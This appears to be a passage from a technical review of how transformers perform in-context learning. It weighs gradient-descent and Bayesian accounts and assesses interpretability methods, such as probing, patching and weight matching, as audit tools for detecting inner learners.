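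Deutch and colleagues had responded to an earlier version of this argument by noting that gradient descent also depends on order if it takes one example at a time, as it did in Dai and colleagues' experiment. Shen and colleagues compared such variants too, and in-context learning was still more sensitive to order. But they trained for up to 200 passes through the examples and measured sensitivity every 20. Gradient descent became less sensitive to order as training went on, so these measurements do not show how in-context learning compares with a single pass, which is the closest counterpart to reading a prompt once.

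They also compared in-context learning with fine-tuning on four datasets, using one, two, four or eight examples. They fine-tuned either the whole model or only the value matrix of one layer, where the small internal model might be. Besides accuracy, they measured how many of the ten most probable next tokens the two methods shared, and how similar the probabilities of those tokens were. As a baseline, they compared in-context learning with itself after reordering the examples. The fine-tuned models agreed with in-context learning much less than the reordered prompts agreed with one another.

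With eight examples, fine-tuning reached 36% to 49% accuracy, depending on the dataset. It took 512 examples to reach 65% to 75%, which Shen and colleagues describe as comparable to in-context learning with far fewer examples. They suggest that the model may recognize the task from the examples and then use prior knowledge, as Pan and colleagues proposed.

Low agreement cannot show that one of the two methods is not gradient descent, however. When Shen and colleagues compared models fine-tuned with different learning rates and numbers of passes, most pairs also had few top tokens in common. With a single example, in-context learning had almost the same accuracy as one of the fine-tuning variants on each dataset, but the best-matching variant differed between datasets.

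Their argument from the weights is also weak. In the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would be zero at LLaMA's size, and LLaMA's actual matrices are far less sparse. But rotating the coordinates of the residual stream would fill in those zeros without changing what the attention layer computes, so dense matrices do not rule out the algorithm.

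Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not try every subset of weights, and that the claim they tested, equivalence for any pretrained model and any task, may be too strong. Given their results, ordinary fine-tuning is a poor description of in-context learning in these models. The results are weaker evidence about whether in-context learning trains a small model whose parameters exist only in the activations, because fine-tuning a value matrix does not reproduce that process.

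### Context as an exact change of weights

In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove that a context has exactly the same effect on a transformer block as a change in the weights of its multi-layer perceptron.

The proof is short. Let a be the attention output for a query on its own, and a_C the output when the context is present. The perceptron first multiplies its input by a matrix W. Define

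ΔW = W(a_C − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖².

Because aᵀa = ‖a‖², we get (W + ΔW)a = Wa_C, so the changed weights without the context give exactly the same result as the original weights with it. ΔW has rank one, meaning it is a column vector times a row vector, and it is the smallest matrix that satisfies this equation. If the block also adds its input to its output, as blocks in most transformers do, a second correction is needed, for example to a bias.

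The identity is almost trivial for single numbers. Suppose the weight is 2, and the attention output is 3 without the context and 5 with it. The product with the context is 10, and a weight of 10/3 gives the same product without the context. Dividing 10 by 3 is always possible, so finding this weight doesn't explain how the context changed the attention output from 3 to 5.

Later work extends the result to realistic architectures. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) includes a test on a five-layer transformer trained on linear regression. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) cover the designs of Gemma, Llama, Mistral and others. They removed the prompt from Gemma 3 (1B and 4B) and Falcon 7B and changed the weights instead. In high-precision arithmetic, the altered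 models produced the same tokens as the originals. In a lower-precision format, a first version of the method matched 87.5% of Gemma's tokens, and a more stable version matched all of them.

The procedure cannot replace reading the prompt, because the experimenter first has to run the model with the prompt to find out what the changed weights must reproduce. The experimenter also has to recalculate the change for every new token.

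Dherin and colleagues then describe the weight changes as gradient descent. As a context grows token by token, the equivalent weights form a sequence W₀, W₁, W₂, …, and each change is a gradient step on some loss. But they point out that this is true of any sequence. If a thermometer rises from 15 to 18 degrees, its reading has taken a gradient step with learning rate 1 on the loss L(T) = −3T, which was chosen to fit the step. Calling a process gradient descent is informative only if the loss is specified without looking at the steps.

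### Why an identity cannot detect an inner learner

A test can detect an inner learner only if its result would be different, or at least less likely, in a network without one. The weight-change identity holds for any weights, including, as Dherin and colleagues state, a network's weights at initialisation. It also holds for a network that copies from the context, one that looks up stored answers and one in which the context only adds noise. Confirming the identity in a trained model, even to six decimal places, therefore checks the experiment's arithmetic and should not change the estimated probability that the model contains an inner learner.

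Goldwaser and colleagues also concede that rewriting a context as a change of weights does not imply that the transformer runs this learning algorithm. They note that infinitely many weight changes would give the same output, and that they chose theirs partly because it is small and easy to interpret.

The weight changes implied by the identity can still differ between networks. In a small regression transformer, Dherin and colleagues compared these changes with those from actual fine-tuning on the same examples. Both lowered the error in similar ways and pointed in similar directions, which the identity does not guarantee. Untrained networks would be a useful baseline here too, for the reason Deutch and colleagues gave. In another test, as the context grew, the implied changes shrank towards zero when the block used attention but stayed erratic when it used a recurrent layer, although the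 identity holds for both.

The identity also leaves open whether one weight change works for every query. A learner that fits a single model to the examples should be able to apply that model to any new input, but the exact weight change differs for each query. In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) used least squares to combine many query-specific changes into a single fixed change. They tested this change on Gemma 3 1B with the instruction removed from the prompt.

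| Task | Original model with instruction | Changed model without instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying numbers | 100% | 100% |
| French to English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Naming a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Looking up a made-up dictionary, 4 entries | 100% | 100% |
| Looking up a made-up dictionary, 32 entries | 100% | 91% |

A fixed change can therefore reproduce much, but not all, of a prompt's effect. Accuracy on the dictionaries also fell significantly when the questions were worded differently from those used to calculate the change. The experimenters calculated the change by solving a least-squares problem on recorded activations, so its success shows that the prompt's effect is roughly the same across queries, not that the model fits anything when it reads the prompt.

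### Task vectors and function vectors

A rival account is that the model compresses the examples into a code for the task, which later layers use to answer. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) report causal evidence for this in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. They gave models several examples of a task, such as countries with their capitals, then copied the activations at the last position in a middle layer into a run that contained a new query but no examples. The models performed the task nearly as well as with the examples. When the second run contained examples of a different task, the models usually still performed the first task.

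Todd and colleagues (2023) traced a similar code to particular attention heads in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. They shuffled the labels in a prompt so that it no longer showed the task, then replaced one head's output at a time with its output from an intact prompt to find which heads brought back the correct answer. They averaged each of the most effective heads' outputs over many prompts and added the averages together. Inserting this sum, called a *function vector*, into a prompt without examples made the model carry out the task, even in text very different from the original prompts.

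Transplanting the vector gives much better evidence about mechanism than similarity scores do, because it changes the output in a specific, predictable way. But this evidence mostly supports task recognition. Models already learned capitals, antonyms and translations in outer training, so the vector may only select one of these tasks. The vector also still works after averaging over prompts, which removes whatever was particular to one set of examples.

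The transplants do not rule out learning from data, because they show where the model holds a result but not how it computed it. A few gradient steps could in principle produce the transplanted vector. A more informative test would transplant a value that the model could only get from the prompt, such as w in y = wx with a new w in each prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something close to this in small networks, but it mostly failed.

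### Temporal-difference errors in Llama

The best evidence that a large language model updates an estimate from data comes from reinforcement learning, where a learner has to find out from rewards which actions are worth taking. In *temporal-difference learning*, the learner keeps an estimate Q of the future reward from each action in each state. After an action, it receives a reward r and sees the next state, whose best action has an estimated value Q′. The error is

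δ = r + γQ′ − Q,

where γ discounts later rewards, and the learner adds a fraction of δ to Q. If Q = 2, r = 1, γ = 0.9 and Q′ = 5, the error is 3.5, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the new estimate is 2.35.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 70B three simple reinforcement learning tasks as text. Using sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as combinations of a few active features, they found features that closely matched temporal-difference errors. Interfering with these features disrupted the model's behaviour and its later value estimates, so the model was using them.

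These results are closer to learning than to retrieval. The rewards appear only in the prompt, so the model cannot have stored the value of each action before reading it, and an error signal is useful only for revising an estimate. It is less certain that the model uses this specific algorithm. Other signals, such as how unexpected a reward is, also correlate with δ, and disrupting a feature does not show that the model uses it in this formula.

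A temporal-difference update is also a gradient step on δ²/2 if one treats the target r + γQ′ as fixed. Even if Llama uses exactly this rule, the step changes a few value estimates in its activations. That would support the weak version of the claim for one kind of task but would not make in-context learning a form of fine-tuning.

### The state of the question in 2026

No single account covers all of these results. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey, lists in-context learning among the phenomena of large language models that are hard to unify under one theory. A model may use different methods for different prompts, retrieving a known task when the examples match one and estimating something new when they do not. The 2026 patching experiments on hidden Markov models did not settle whether gradient descent is one of these methods.

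The direct comparisons with fine-tuning cover only small models by current standards. Dai and colleagues tested models with up to 2.7 billion parameters, and Deutch and colleagues used a single model with 1.3 billion. Shen and colleagues tested four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on one dataset and found that the gap between in-context learning and fine-tuning did not change significantly with size. There is evidence for function vectors and temporal-difference signals in models with up to 70 billion parameters, but on simple tasks. It is not known whether larger models rely more on estimation. All of these causal experiments require access to a model's activations, which the developers of the leading commercial systems do not generally give to outsiders.

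## Can a network's internal states be matched to Bayesian updating?

Researchers have partly matched the internal states of small networks to Bayesian updating. They can calculate the Bayesian state from the network's state, but when they calculate a network state from the Bayesian one and put it into the network, the network does not always reproduce its original output. The first test is easier to pass, because a network that stored its whole input would pass much of it. Most tests of language models compare only predictions, and several have found departures from Bayesian behaviour.

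### What a match requires

If every bias of the earlier coin is equally likely beforehand, a Bayesian predictor needs only the counts of heads and tails. Let α and β be these counts plus one. The predictor then gives heads a probability of α/(α + β) on the next toss. After heads-tails-heads, its state (α, β) is (3, 2) and the probability of heads is 0.6. Tails-heads-heads leads to the same state, because the order of the tosses carries no information about the coin.

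For a network to match this predictor, its internal state must determine α and β and change with each toss as they do. A stricter match also requires sequences with the same number of heads and tails, such as heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, to leave the network in the same state, so that the state contains no information beyond the posterior.

Two Bayesian states can agree on the next prediction but differ on later ones. After one head and one tail, the state is (2, 2), and after ten of each it is (11, 11). Both give heads a probability of 0.5, but one more head raises it to 0.6 in the first case and only to 0.52 in the second. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* therefore assigns two histories to the same *predictive state* only if they give the same probabilities for the entire future. These states are the smallest summary of the past that allows the best possible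 prediction at every later step.

### Translating between a network and a Bayesian agent

Mikulik and colleagues looked for this kind of match in recurrent networks, on 14 tasks with exact Bayesian solutions. In ten of them, the network predicted coin flips, three-way draws, or samples from exponential or Gaussian distributions. In the other four, it chose between two slot machines. Each episode lasted 20 steps and had new parameters, which the network could learn only from the episode itself.

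A good player of the slot machines sometimes tries the one that has paid less so far, because doing so provides information. The Bayesian agent therefore uses *Gittins indices*, scores that include the value of what another try might reveal.

In behaviour, the trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the Bayesian agents. Mikulik and colleagues then compared internal states in four steps:

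1. They gave both agents the same observations. In the slot-machine tasks, the trained network chose the actions, and the Bayesian agent received the same actions and rewards.
2. They reduced the network's memory from 64 or 512 numbers to its leading principal components, using as many as the Bayesian state has numbers (two to four). In trained networks, these components held 88% to 97% of the variance.
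3. They trained a small neural network with three hidden layers to translate one agent's states into the other's.
4. On 500 new episodes, they measured how far the translated states were from the real ones, and how much the output changed when the second agent continued from the translated state.

When the researchers translated the network's states into Bayesian ones, both the states and the outputs agreed closely. When they translated in the other direction, the states were again close in almost all tasks, but the outputs sometimes differed noticeably.

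Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks keep more information than they need. If heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave a network in different states, both can be translated into the Bayesian state (3, 2), but no translation can recover both from it. Nothing in outer training rewards a network for merging the two. Part of the asymmetry may also come from the method. To build a full network state from a Bayesian one, the researchers set the remaining principal components to their average values, a combination that may never occur in normal use.

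### Why untrained networks can pass

In the slot-machine tasks, networks with random weights also scored well on state similarity, often not significantly worse than trained ones. Mikulik and colleagues think this is a *reservoir effect*, in which a large random recurrent network ends up in a different internal state for almost every input history. That state preserves the whole history, so the translation can calculate the Bayesian state from it.

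A memory that stores a single number m illustrates this. At each toss, the memory halves m and then adds 1 if the coin lands heads. Starting from zero, heads-tails-heads gives 1.25, tails-heads-heads gives 1.5 and heads-heads-tails gives 0.75. All eight sequences of three tosses give different values, so a flexible translation can recover the number of heads even though the memory doesn't store a count. A linear translation cannot, because tails-tails-heads has only one head but gives 1, which lies between 0.75 and 1.25, both values for two heads.

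An untrained network fails the output comparison because its random output layer does not turn the stored history into good predictions. But a trained network that stored its whole history and predicted well could pass both the output comparison and the state test when its states are translated into Bayesian ones. Passing the state test in this direction therefore adds less to the behavioural match than it seems to. Reducing the memory to a few components makes the stored history harder to exploit, but the untrained networks in the slot-machine tasks still passed the state test. Translating Bayesian states into network states would exclude a network that stores its history, but the match in that direction was imperfect.

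### The geometry of beliefs

Shai and colleagues allowed only a linear map between activations and beliefs, so the map itself could do much less of the inference. They studied a source called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about its hidden state consists of three probabilities that sum to one, so it is a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each new token moves the point according to Bayes' rule. The points reached by all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

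Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on this source and recorded the 64 numbers in its final residual stream for every possible input. They used linear regression to map these activations to beliefs, and the mapped points closely reproduced the fractal. The fractal still appeared on new data when they fitted the map to only 20% of the inputs. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the mapped points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the map could not have produced the fractal from unrelated activations. The fractal emerged gradually during outer training, so a reservoir effect is an unlikely explanation.

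For Mess3, however, different beliefs also give different next-token probabilities, so any network that predicts the next token well must have much of the same geometry in its internal states, whether or not it represents the beliefs themselves.

A stronger test needs different beliefs that give the same next prediction. This happens with the source that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. After seeing 0 and then 1, a predictor that started without knowing its position in the cycle can be certain that the random digit comes next. After 1 and then 0, the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. Both beliefs give each digit a probability of 0.5, but only in the first case is the digit after next certain to be 0. A predictor that kept only the probabilities for the next digit could not distinguish the two cases.

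Shai and colleagues ran this kind of test on a source that emits two random bits followed by their XOR. An observer can hold 36 beliefs about the source's hidden state, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the beliefs decoded from the network matched distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31). The network therefore kept distinctions that don't affect the next-token prediction. The researchers found the full geometry only when they combined the activations of all layers.

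They note that a transformer built by hand solves this task without representing the beliefs linearly. The task therefore does not require the linear geometry found in trained networks. That geometry also does not show how the network gets from one belief to the next. The later interventions on a Mess3 network showed that its output depends on the belief, but did not identify a circuit that updates the belief.

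### Tracking a hidden state or learning the rules

Shai and colleagues' networks only had to track the hidden state of a known source. Mikulik and colleagues' networks had to estimate parameters that changed with every episode, which is closer to learning the rules.

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) used both kinds of task in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*. They trained small transformers on what they call *Bayesian wind tunnels*, tasks with a known exact posterior and too many possible rules to memorise. They mainly compared the entropy, or uncertainty, of the network's predictions with that of the Bayesian predictions. Because different distributions can have the same entropy, they also compared the full distributions in two of the tasks and found very small differences.

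One task used hidden Markov models with five hidden states. Each sequence came from a new source and began with a header that encoded the source's probabilities, so the network had to apply these probabilities, not learn them. Over the 20 positions used in training, the entropy of its predictions differed from the Bayesian value by an average of 0.000075 bits. The error rose to 0.013 bits over 30 positions and 0.029 over 50, without a jump at the training length. This suggests that the network repeats one update rule instead of using a separate solution for each position. However, the size of the error depends on the setup, and another transformer of about the same size, used to compare architectures, had an error of 0.049 bits.

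In the other task, each sequence used a new secret code that paired 20 input symbols one to one with 20 outputs. After k pairs, the Bayesian prediction for a new input gives equal probability to the 20 − k outputs that have not appeared. The transformer's error was 0.003 bits. This is an easy case of learning from the input because, although there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible codes, a network can make the correct prediction by excluding the outputs it has seen.

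Agarwal and colleagues also looked inside the network that learned the codes. In deeper layers, attention concentrated on the candidates that were still possible. The attention outputs lay along a curve ordered by the entropy of the posterior, which they interpret as a representation of uncertainty. But for a new input, this entropy depends only on how many pairs have come before, so a network that merely counted pairs could produce the same curve.

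An LSTM did nearly as well as a transformer on the codes but failed on the hidden Markov models, with an error of 0.41 bits. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that LSTMs can accumulate evidence about something fixed but did not learn to update a belief about a state that changes. This limit can't apply to recurrent networks in general, because Shai and colleagues cite work in which recurrent networks represented the belief geometry of Mess3 and the XOR source. The LSTM may have failed because it had to apply different rules to each sequence.

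In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) added uncertainty about the kind of rule. Each code used 16 symbols and was either arbitrary or a rotation, which adds the same number to every input and wraps around at 16. Any first input-output pair fits some rotation. If the code is arbitrary, the second pair has a 1 in 15 chance of fitting the same rotation, and if it does, the third has a 1 in 14 chance. If both kinds were equally likely at the start, the probability of a rotation is 94% after two pairs that fit the same rotation and 99.5% after three.

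A transformer trained with ordinary numbers as symbols came within 0.12 bits of the Bayesian entropy. With arbitrary labels that stayed the same across sequences, the error was 0.009 bits. When the symbols received new random labels in every sequence, the error was 1.28 bits, even though a header gave their order. Bayesian inference does not depend on the labels, so the transformer failed to carry out the inference. A model with over 100 times as many parameters failed in the same way.

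Even with changing labels, the network succeeded on codes that swap symbols in pairs (a → b implies b → a). Detecting such codes requires matching symbols but no arithmetic. A close match with Bayesian updating in one family of tasks is therefore weak evidence of a similar match in another, even for the same architecture.

In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) trained a transformer only on artificial sequences, each generated by a new random program. They then froze its weights and gave it Wikipedia text in six languages. Its loss fell from 8 bits per byte to between 0.9 and 2.4 after a million bytes. The transformer had not seen any of these languages in training, so it must have learned their regularities from the text. But good prediction alone does not show that its internal state follows the Bayesian posterior over programs.

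| Experiment | What outer training can fix | What the network must infer from its input |
|---|---|---|
| Shai and colleagues, single sources | All of the source's rules | The current hidden state |
| Agarwal and colleagues, hidden Markov models | How to apply the rules in the header | The current hidden state |
| Agarwal and colleagues, secret codes | That every code is one to one | The pairs in the code |
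| Mikulik and colleagues, prediction and slot machines | The type of distribution | Its parameters |
| Dalal and colleagues, kinds of code | The possible kinds | The kind and the code itself |
| Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich, artificial sequences | The range of programs | The program's rules and its current state |

### Do language models predict like Bayesians?

Xie and colleagues (2021) gave the first theoretical account of in-context learning as Bayesian inference. In their setting, a hidden concept determines which hidden Markov model generates a text. A transformer trained on many such texts learns to infer the concept, using the examples in a prompt as evidence. This is task recognition, since the model selects a concept from a mixture it was trained on. Dalal and colleagues point out that the account compares the model with the Bayesian optimum only asymptotically or qualitatively.

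It is hard to test whether a pretrained language model performs Bayesian updating because nobody can write down the model's prior. One way around this is to test the *martingale* property, which holds for every prior. If the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian predictor's current probability for an outcome must equal the average of its probabilities for that outcome after the next observation, weighted by the probability it assigns to each possible observation.

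In the coin example, the probability of heads after two heads and one tail is 0.6. Another head would raise it to 4/6, and a tail would lower it to 3/6. The expected next probability is therefore 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6, as required. A different predictor might always give 0.8 to whichever side is ahead and 0.5 when they are level. After the same tosses, it would give heads 0.8, but its expected next probability would be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74, so no prior over coins could produce its predictions.

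Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) applied tests based on this property to language models. They found violations and concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian for data whose order does not matter. However, a model trained on text may treat order as informative even when it isn't, and a Bayesian predictor that did the same could also violate the property.

Passing the test would not be enough to show Bayesian updating either. Suppose a predictor counts heads as 1 and tails as 0, and moves its probability of heads a quarter of the way toward each result. Its average change is zero under its own predictions, so the martingale property holds. But starting from 0.5, it gives heads a probability of 0.60 after heads-tails-heads and 0.65 after tails-heads-heads, whereas a Bayesian predictor for a coin with a fixed bias gives the same probability after both.

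Another approach is to choose a prior and calculate its predictions exactly. In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) enumerated all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions on a very simple machine and gave shorter programs more prior weight. After each example, the exact predictor discards the programs that the example contradicts and takes a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions.

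To check that their measure can distinguish inference from superficial matching, they scored deliberately wrong predictors on problems drawn from a smaller version of this prior. The loss of a predictor based only on how often each output had occurred was 2.2 bits higher than the exact predictor's after twelve examples. The loss of one that copied the output of the most similar input was about 13 bits higher.

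Language models answered up to 92% of the questions correctly, but of the 46 model configurations whose probabilities were available, 45 were farther from the reference than a predictor that gives 0, 1 and "end" equal chances at every step. Larger models were more accurate but no closer to the reference. Ozelim and Zenil warn against reading this gap as irrationality. The prompt stated that a fixed program had produced the examples, but not which machine it ran on or how likely each program was, so a model could update perfectly from a different prior and still be far from the reference.

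They therefore added a test that does not depend on their reference. Suppose a Bayesian predictor gives the true program a prior weight of 1/1,024, and that program always produces the same output. The predictor must give the whole correct output a probability of at least 1/1,024, so its total loss cannot exceed 10 bits. The models' loss exceeded 10 bits in 86.7% of 23,998 sequences. To count as Bayesian, they would need priors that give the true program a weight below 1/1,024 in those cases. Short sequences cannot rule out such priors, so this result weakens the case for a Bayesian account without refuting it.

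Dalal and colleagues also tested leading language models on their tasks. The models behaved in a broadly Bayesian way, but their errors were about 55 times larger than those of the small network trained for the purpose. That figure is rough because the researchers had to estimate the models' probabilities from the top five tokens or small samples.

### Do the Bayesian and gradient accounts conflict?

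The Bayesian and gradient accounts can both be true of the same network, because the first describes which predictions are best and the second describes a way to compute predictions. Agarwal and colleagues give the standard proof that the usual −log p loss is lowest, on average over the training tasks, when the network outputs the Bayesian predictive distribution. The proof applies to any architecture and does not specify how a network should compute this distribution, or whether it can.

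Gradient descent can sometimes reach the same estimate as Bayesian updating. For the model y = wx and the points (1, 2) and (2, 5), with a zero-mean normal prior on w and normal noise, both of variance 1, the Bayesian estimate of w is 2. Gradient descent on the corresponding ridge objective can use the rule w ← w + 0.1(12 − 6w). Starting from zero, it gives 1.2, 1.68, 1.87 and so on, approaching 2.

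For the coin, the match is exact at every step. If p is the Bayesian probability of heads after n tosses and x is the next toss, the new probability is

p + (x − p)/(n + 3).

This update is a gradient step on the squared error ½(x − p)² with a learning rate of 1/(n + 3). The predictor that always used a quarter of the difference also took gradient steps on this error, but its fixed learning rate made the result depend on the order of the tosses.

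The accounts do predict different outputs in several cases:

- **Priors that are not Gaussian.** Suppose that w is either 1 or −1 with equal probability, the noise has variance 1, and the only example is x = 1 with target y. The Bayesian estimate of w is tanh(y), which is 0.46 for y = 0.5 and 0.96 for y = 2. Gradient descent on squared error from zero gives an estimate proportional to y, so it must grow by a factor of four. Rescaling the targets therefore separates the two.
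- **Finite lists of tasks.** Gradient descent can approach weight vectors that are not on the list, while Bayesian updating can only average the listed ones, as in the comparison by Raventós and colleagues.
- **Too few steps.** A short run of gradient descent can stop far from the Bayesian estimate.
- **Uncertainty.** In the two-point example, the Bayesian prediction has a variance of 2.5 at x = 3 but only 1.04 at x = 0.5. A learner that keeps only the estimate w = 2 cannot know how uncertain that estimate is, so it cannot produce the right variance at both points.

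The variance can be tested only in networks that output probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues trained such a network on three-dimensional regression, and its predictions differed from the exact Bayesian distribution by 0.034 nats. A comparable network without attention differed by 0.22 nats.

Coppola (2026), in *Transformers are Bayesian Networks*, claims that every transformer with sigmoid activations performs a form of Bayesian message passing, even with random weights. Such a result, like the weight-change identity, cannot show what a particular network learned, because it holds for any weights.

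Matching a network's internal states may not distinguish the two accounts either. A gradient learner for the coin has to keep both p and n to use the learning rate 1/(n + 3). These values exactly determine the Bayesian counts, α = p(n + 2) and β = (1 − p)(n + 2), and p and n can be recovered from the counts. Since this holds at every step, the gradient learner and the Bayesian predictor are the same state machine described in two ways.

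## How reliable is each method as an audit tool?

No single method can reliably show whether an unfamiliar network contains an inner learner. Behavioural tests are easy to run, but many networks without a learner pass them. Internal tests are stricter, but they require access to the network's internals and a good guess about its algorithm. In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers had chosen the training data, so they knew which estimates to look for. An auditor may know little about how the network was trained.

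| Method | Access needed | What a positive result supports | Main false positive | Main false negative | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss by position | Probabilities for the tokens of a given text | Predictions improve with context | Any good predictor, including one that only tracks a known source | A learner that matters only on rare inputs | 13 billion parameters |
| Prediction matching | Answers to chosen inputs, ideally with probabilities | The network behaves like a candidate algorithm on the data tested | A different algorithm with the same answers | The true algorithm is not among the candidates | 8 billion parameters against a broad set of candidates; leading language models against a Bayesian predictor |
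| Probing | Activations | The estimate can be computed from the activations | The probe does the regression itself | The network encodes the estimate non-linearly or never forms it | 70 billion parameters, for reward errors |
| Causal patching | Activations, with the ability to change them | The output depends on the estimate | The patch carries over raw examples or an answer, or creates unnatural activations | A badly fitted probe, or copies of the estimate elsewhere | 70 billion parameters, for function vectors |
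| Weight matching | Weights | The network's parts can carry out the algorithm's steps | The architecture allows little else | The same computation in other coordinates | A few layers, trained on artificial data |

The internal methods are less mature than the model sizes in the last column suggest. Function vectors may only select tasks that a model could already do. The patches of a weight learned from the context were tried only in very small networks and mostly failed.

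Weight matching can miss a learning algorithm even in the simplest networks. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) analyses a single layer of linear attention trained to predict the next element of a sequence. The layer learns to perform a gradient step if the training data meet a certain condition, but otherwise it does not, in general, perform plain gradient descent. An auditor who compared its weights only with plain gradient descent would then find no match, even if the layer were using another rule to estimate something.

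A weight match can also appear in a network that has nothing to learn from its input. Dai and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on a single source, so outer training could set the whole rule in advance, yet the transformer still closely matched an n-gram predictor.

### How much a positive result should count

The value of a positive result depends on how often the test also flags networks without a learner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test flags 90% of networks with an inner learner and 20% of those without, and that 10% of all networks contain one. Out of 1,000 networks, 100 contain a learner, and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 180 of the other 900. Only 90 of the 270 flagged networks, or one in three, contain a learner.

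The same calculation is shorter in odds. The odds before the test are 1 to 9. A positive result multiplies them by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, which gives 1 to 2. This multiplier, called the *likelihood ratio*, measures how strong the evidence is.

With these numbers, reducing false positives helps more than catching the learners the test misses. If the test flagged every network with a learner, the probability that a flagged network has a learner would rise only from 33% to 36%. If the test instead flagged 10% of the networks without a learner, down from 20%, that probability would rise to 50%.

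Loss that falls with context length is weak evidence of a learner, because any good predictor of ordinary sequences benefits from more context. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that loss falls in 99% of networks with a learner and 95% of those without. The likelihood ratio is then 1.04, which raises a prior probability of 10% to only 10.4%. Loss that did not fall would be more informative, lowering the probability from 10% to about 2%.

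Several positive results can make a strong case if the tests fail for different reasons. A positive result from a second, independent test with the error rates of the first example would raise the probability from 33% to 69%. But a network that only stores its examples can pass both a test with a powerful probe and a test that patches the whole residual vector. If that is the most likely false positive in both tests, a second positive result would raise the probability by much less.

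Error rates also depend on what counts as a learner. Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019 that it would be hard to tell whether a given model is a mesa-optimiser, partly because "optimiser" had no general and precise definition. The same difficulty applies to inner learners. One auditor might count a network that chooses among 99 known coins as a recogniser, and another might count it as an estimator. They would then calculate different false positive rates from the same results.

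### Networks with known answers

Researchers can measure a method's error rates by running it on networks whose workings they already know. They need some networks with a learning algorithm built in and others that perform well without one.

The simplest way to plant a learner is to set the weights by hand. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* gives suitable matrices for the one-step gradient construction described earlier. The experimenter then knows every intermediate quantity and can easily check whether a probe or a patch gives the right result. But most of the weights are zero, which may make the algorithm much easier to find than in a trained network.

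The same study introduced the *mesa-layer*, an attention layer that solves a least-squares problem by design. Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, made this layer practical for larger models. They trained language models with 140 million, 440 million and 1 billion parameters in which it takes the place of ordinary attention. For keys k and values v, the layer keeps two running sums,

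G = Σ vkᵀ and H = Σ kkᵀ,

in which older terms can fade. For a query q, its output is

G(H + Λ)⁻¹q,

where Λ is a penalty that outer training sets. This is ridge regression from keys to values. If the keys are 1 and 2 and the values are 2 and 5, without fading, then G = 12 and H = 5. With Λ = 1 and q = 3, the output is 12/6 × 3 = 6, the same as the ridge prediction for these points in the first regression example.

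MesaNet computes (H + Λ)⁻¹q with an iterative method called conjugate gradient. An experimenter could vary the number of steps and check whether a detection method's results change. With no conjugate gradient steps, the output is Gq, which is ordinary linear attention. However, this setting can't serve as a control without a learner, because Gq is also the prediction after one gradient descent step from zero, up to the learning rate.

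In a network with a built-in solver, the experimenter knows that each layer fits a regression but not which variables the regression relates, because outer training determines what the keys and values represent. If a prompt contains examples of y = wx, no layer has to use x as a key and y as a value, so a probe for w could fail even though every layer solves a regression.

MesaNet also shows why loss by position is a poor way to rank networks. At all three sizes, it predicted held-out text better than a transformer with the same base architecture. But the recurrent models in the comparison, including MesaNet, gained most on early tokens, while transformers did better on later ones. A score based on how much loss falls between early and late tokens would therefore tend to favour the transformer, even though MesaNet has the built-in least-squares solver.

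A network without a learning algorithm is a useful control only if it could plausibly pass the test. Untrained networks can reveal when a probe computes the result itself instead of reading it from the network, because their activations can preserve the whole input. But they predict badly, so any behavioural test excludes them. A network trained on one fixed task is harder to rule out because it predicts well. A network trained on a short list of tasks is harder still, because its predictions also improve as the context narrows down which task applies.

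Gibson and colleagues' Markov-chain networks include both recognisers and estimators with the same architecture. The team used measurements of attention to check the results of comparing predictions, and the two methods divided the networks in the same way. In estimators that pool the symbols that followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol, the second layer attended mainly to those symbols, while in recognisers that use which symbol follows which, it spread its attention over much of the sequence. This agreement supports both methods better than success on estimators alone would, because it also shows what the methods find when the estimator is absent.

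A small set of controls leaves a test's false positive rate very uncertain. A test with a 14% false positive rate would still flag none of 20 networks without a learner about 5% of the time. If that test had a detection rate of 90% and the prior probability of a learner were 10%, a positive result would raise that probability to only 42%. The controls must also resemble the network under audit, and there is no obvious way to build a large language model that predicts well but learns nothing from its context.

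### Benchmarks with known circuits

Researchers have built benchmarks with known answers for the related problem of finding a network's *circuit*, the set of components and connections that carries out a particular task. One source of networks with known circuits is Tracr, a tool that compiles programs written in a special language into transformer weights. Compiled networks follow their programs exactly, but most of their weights and activations are zero, so they look very different from trained networks.

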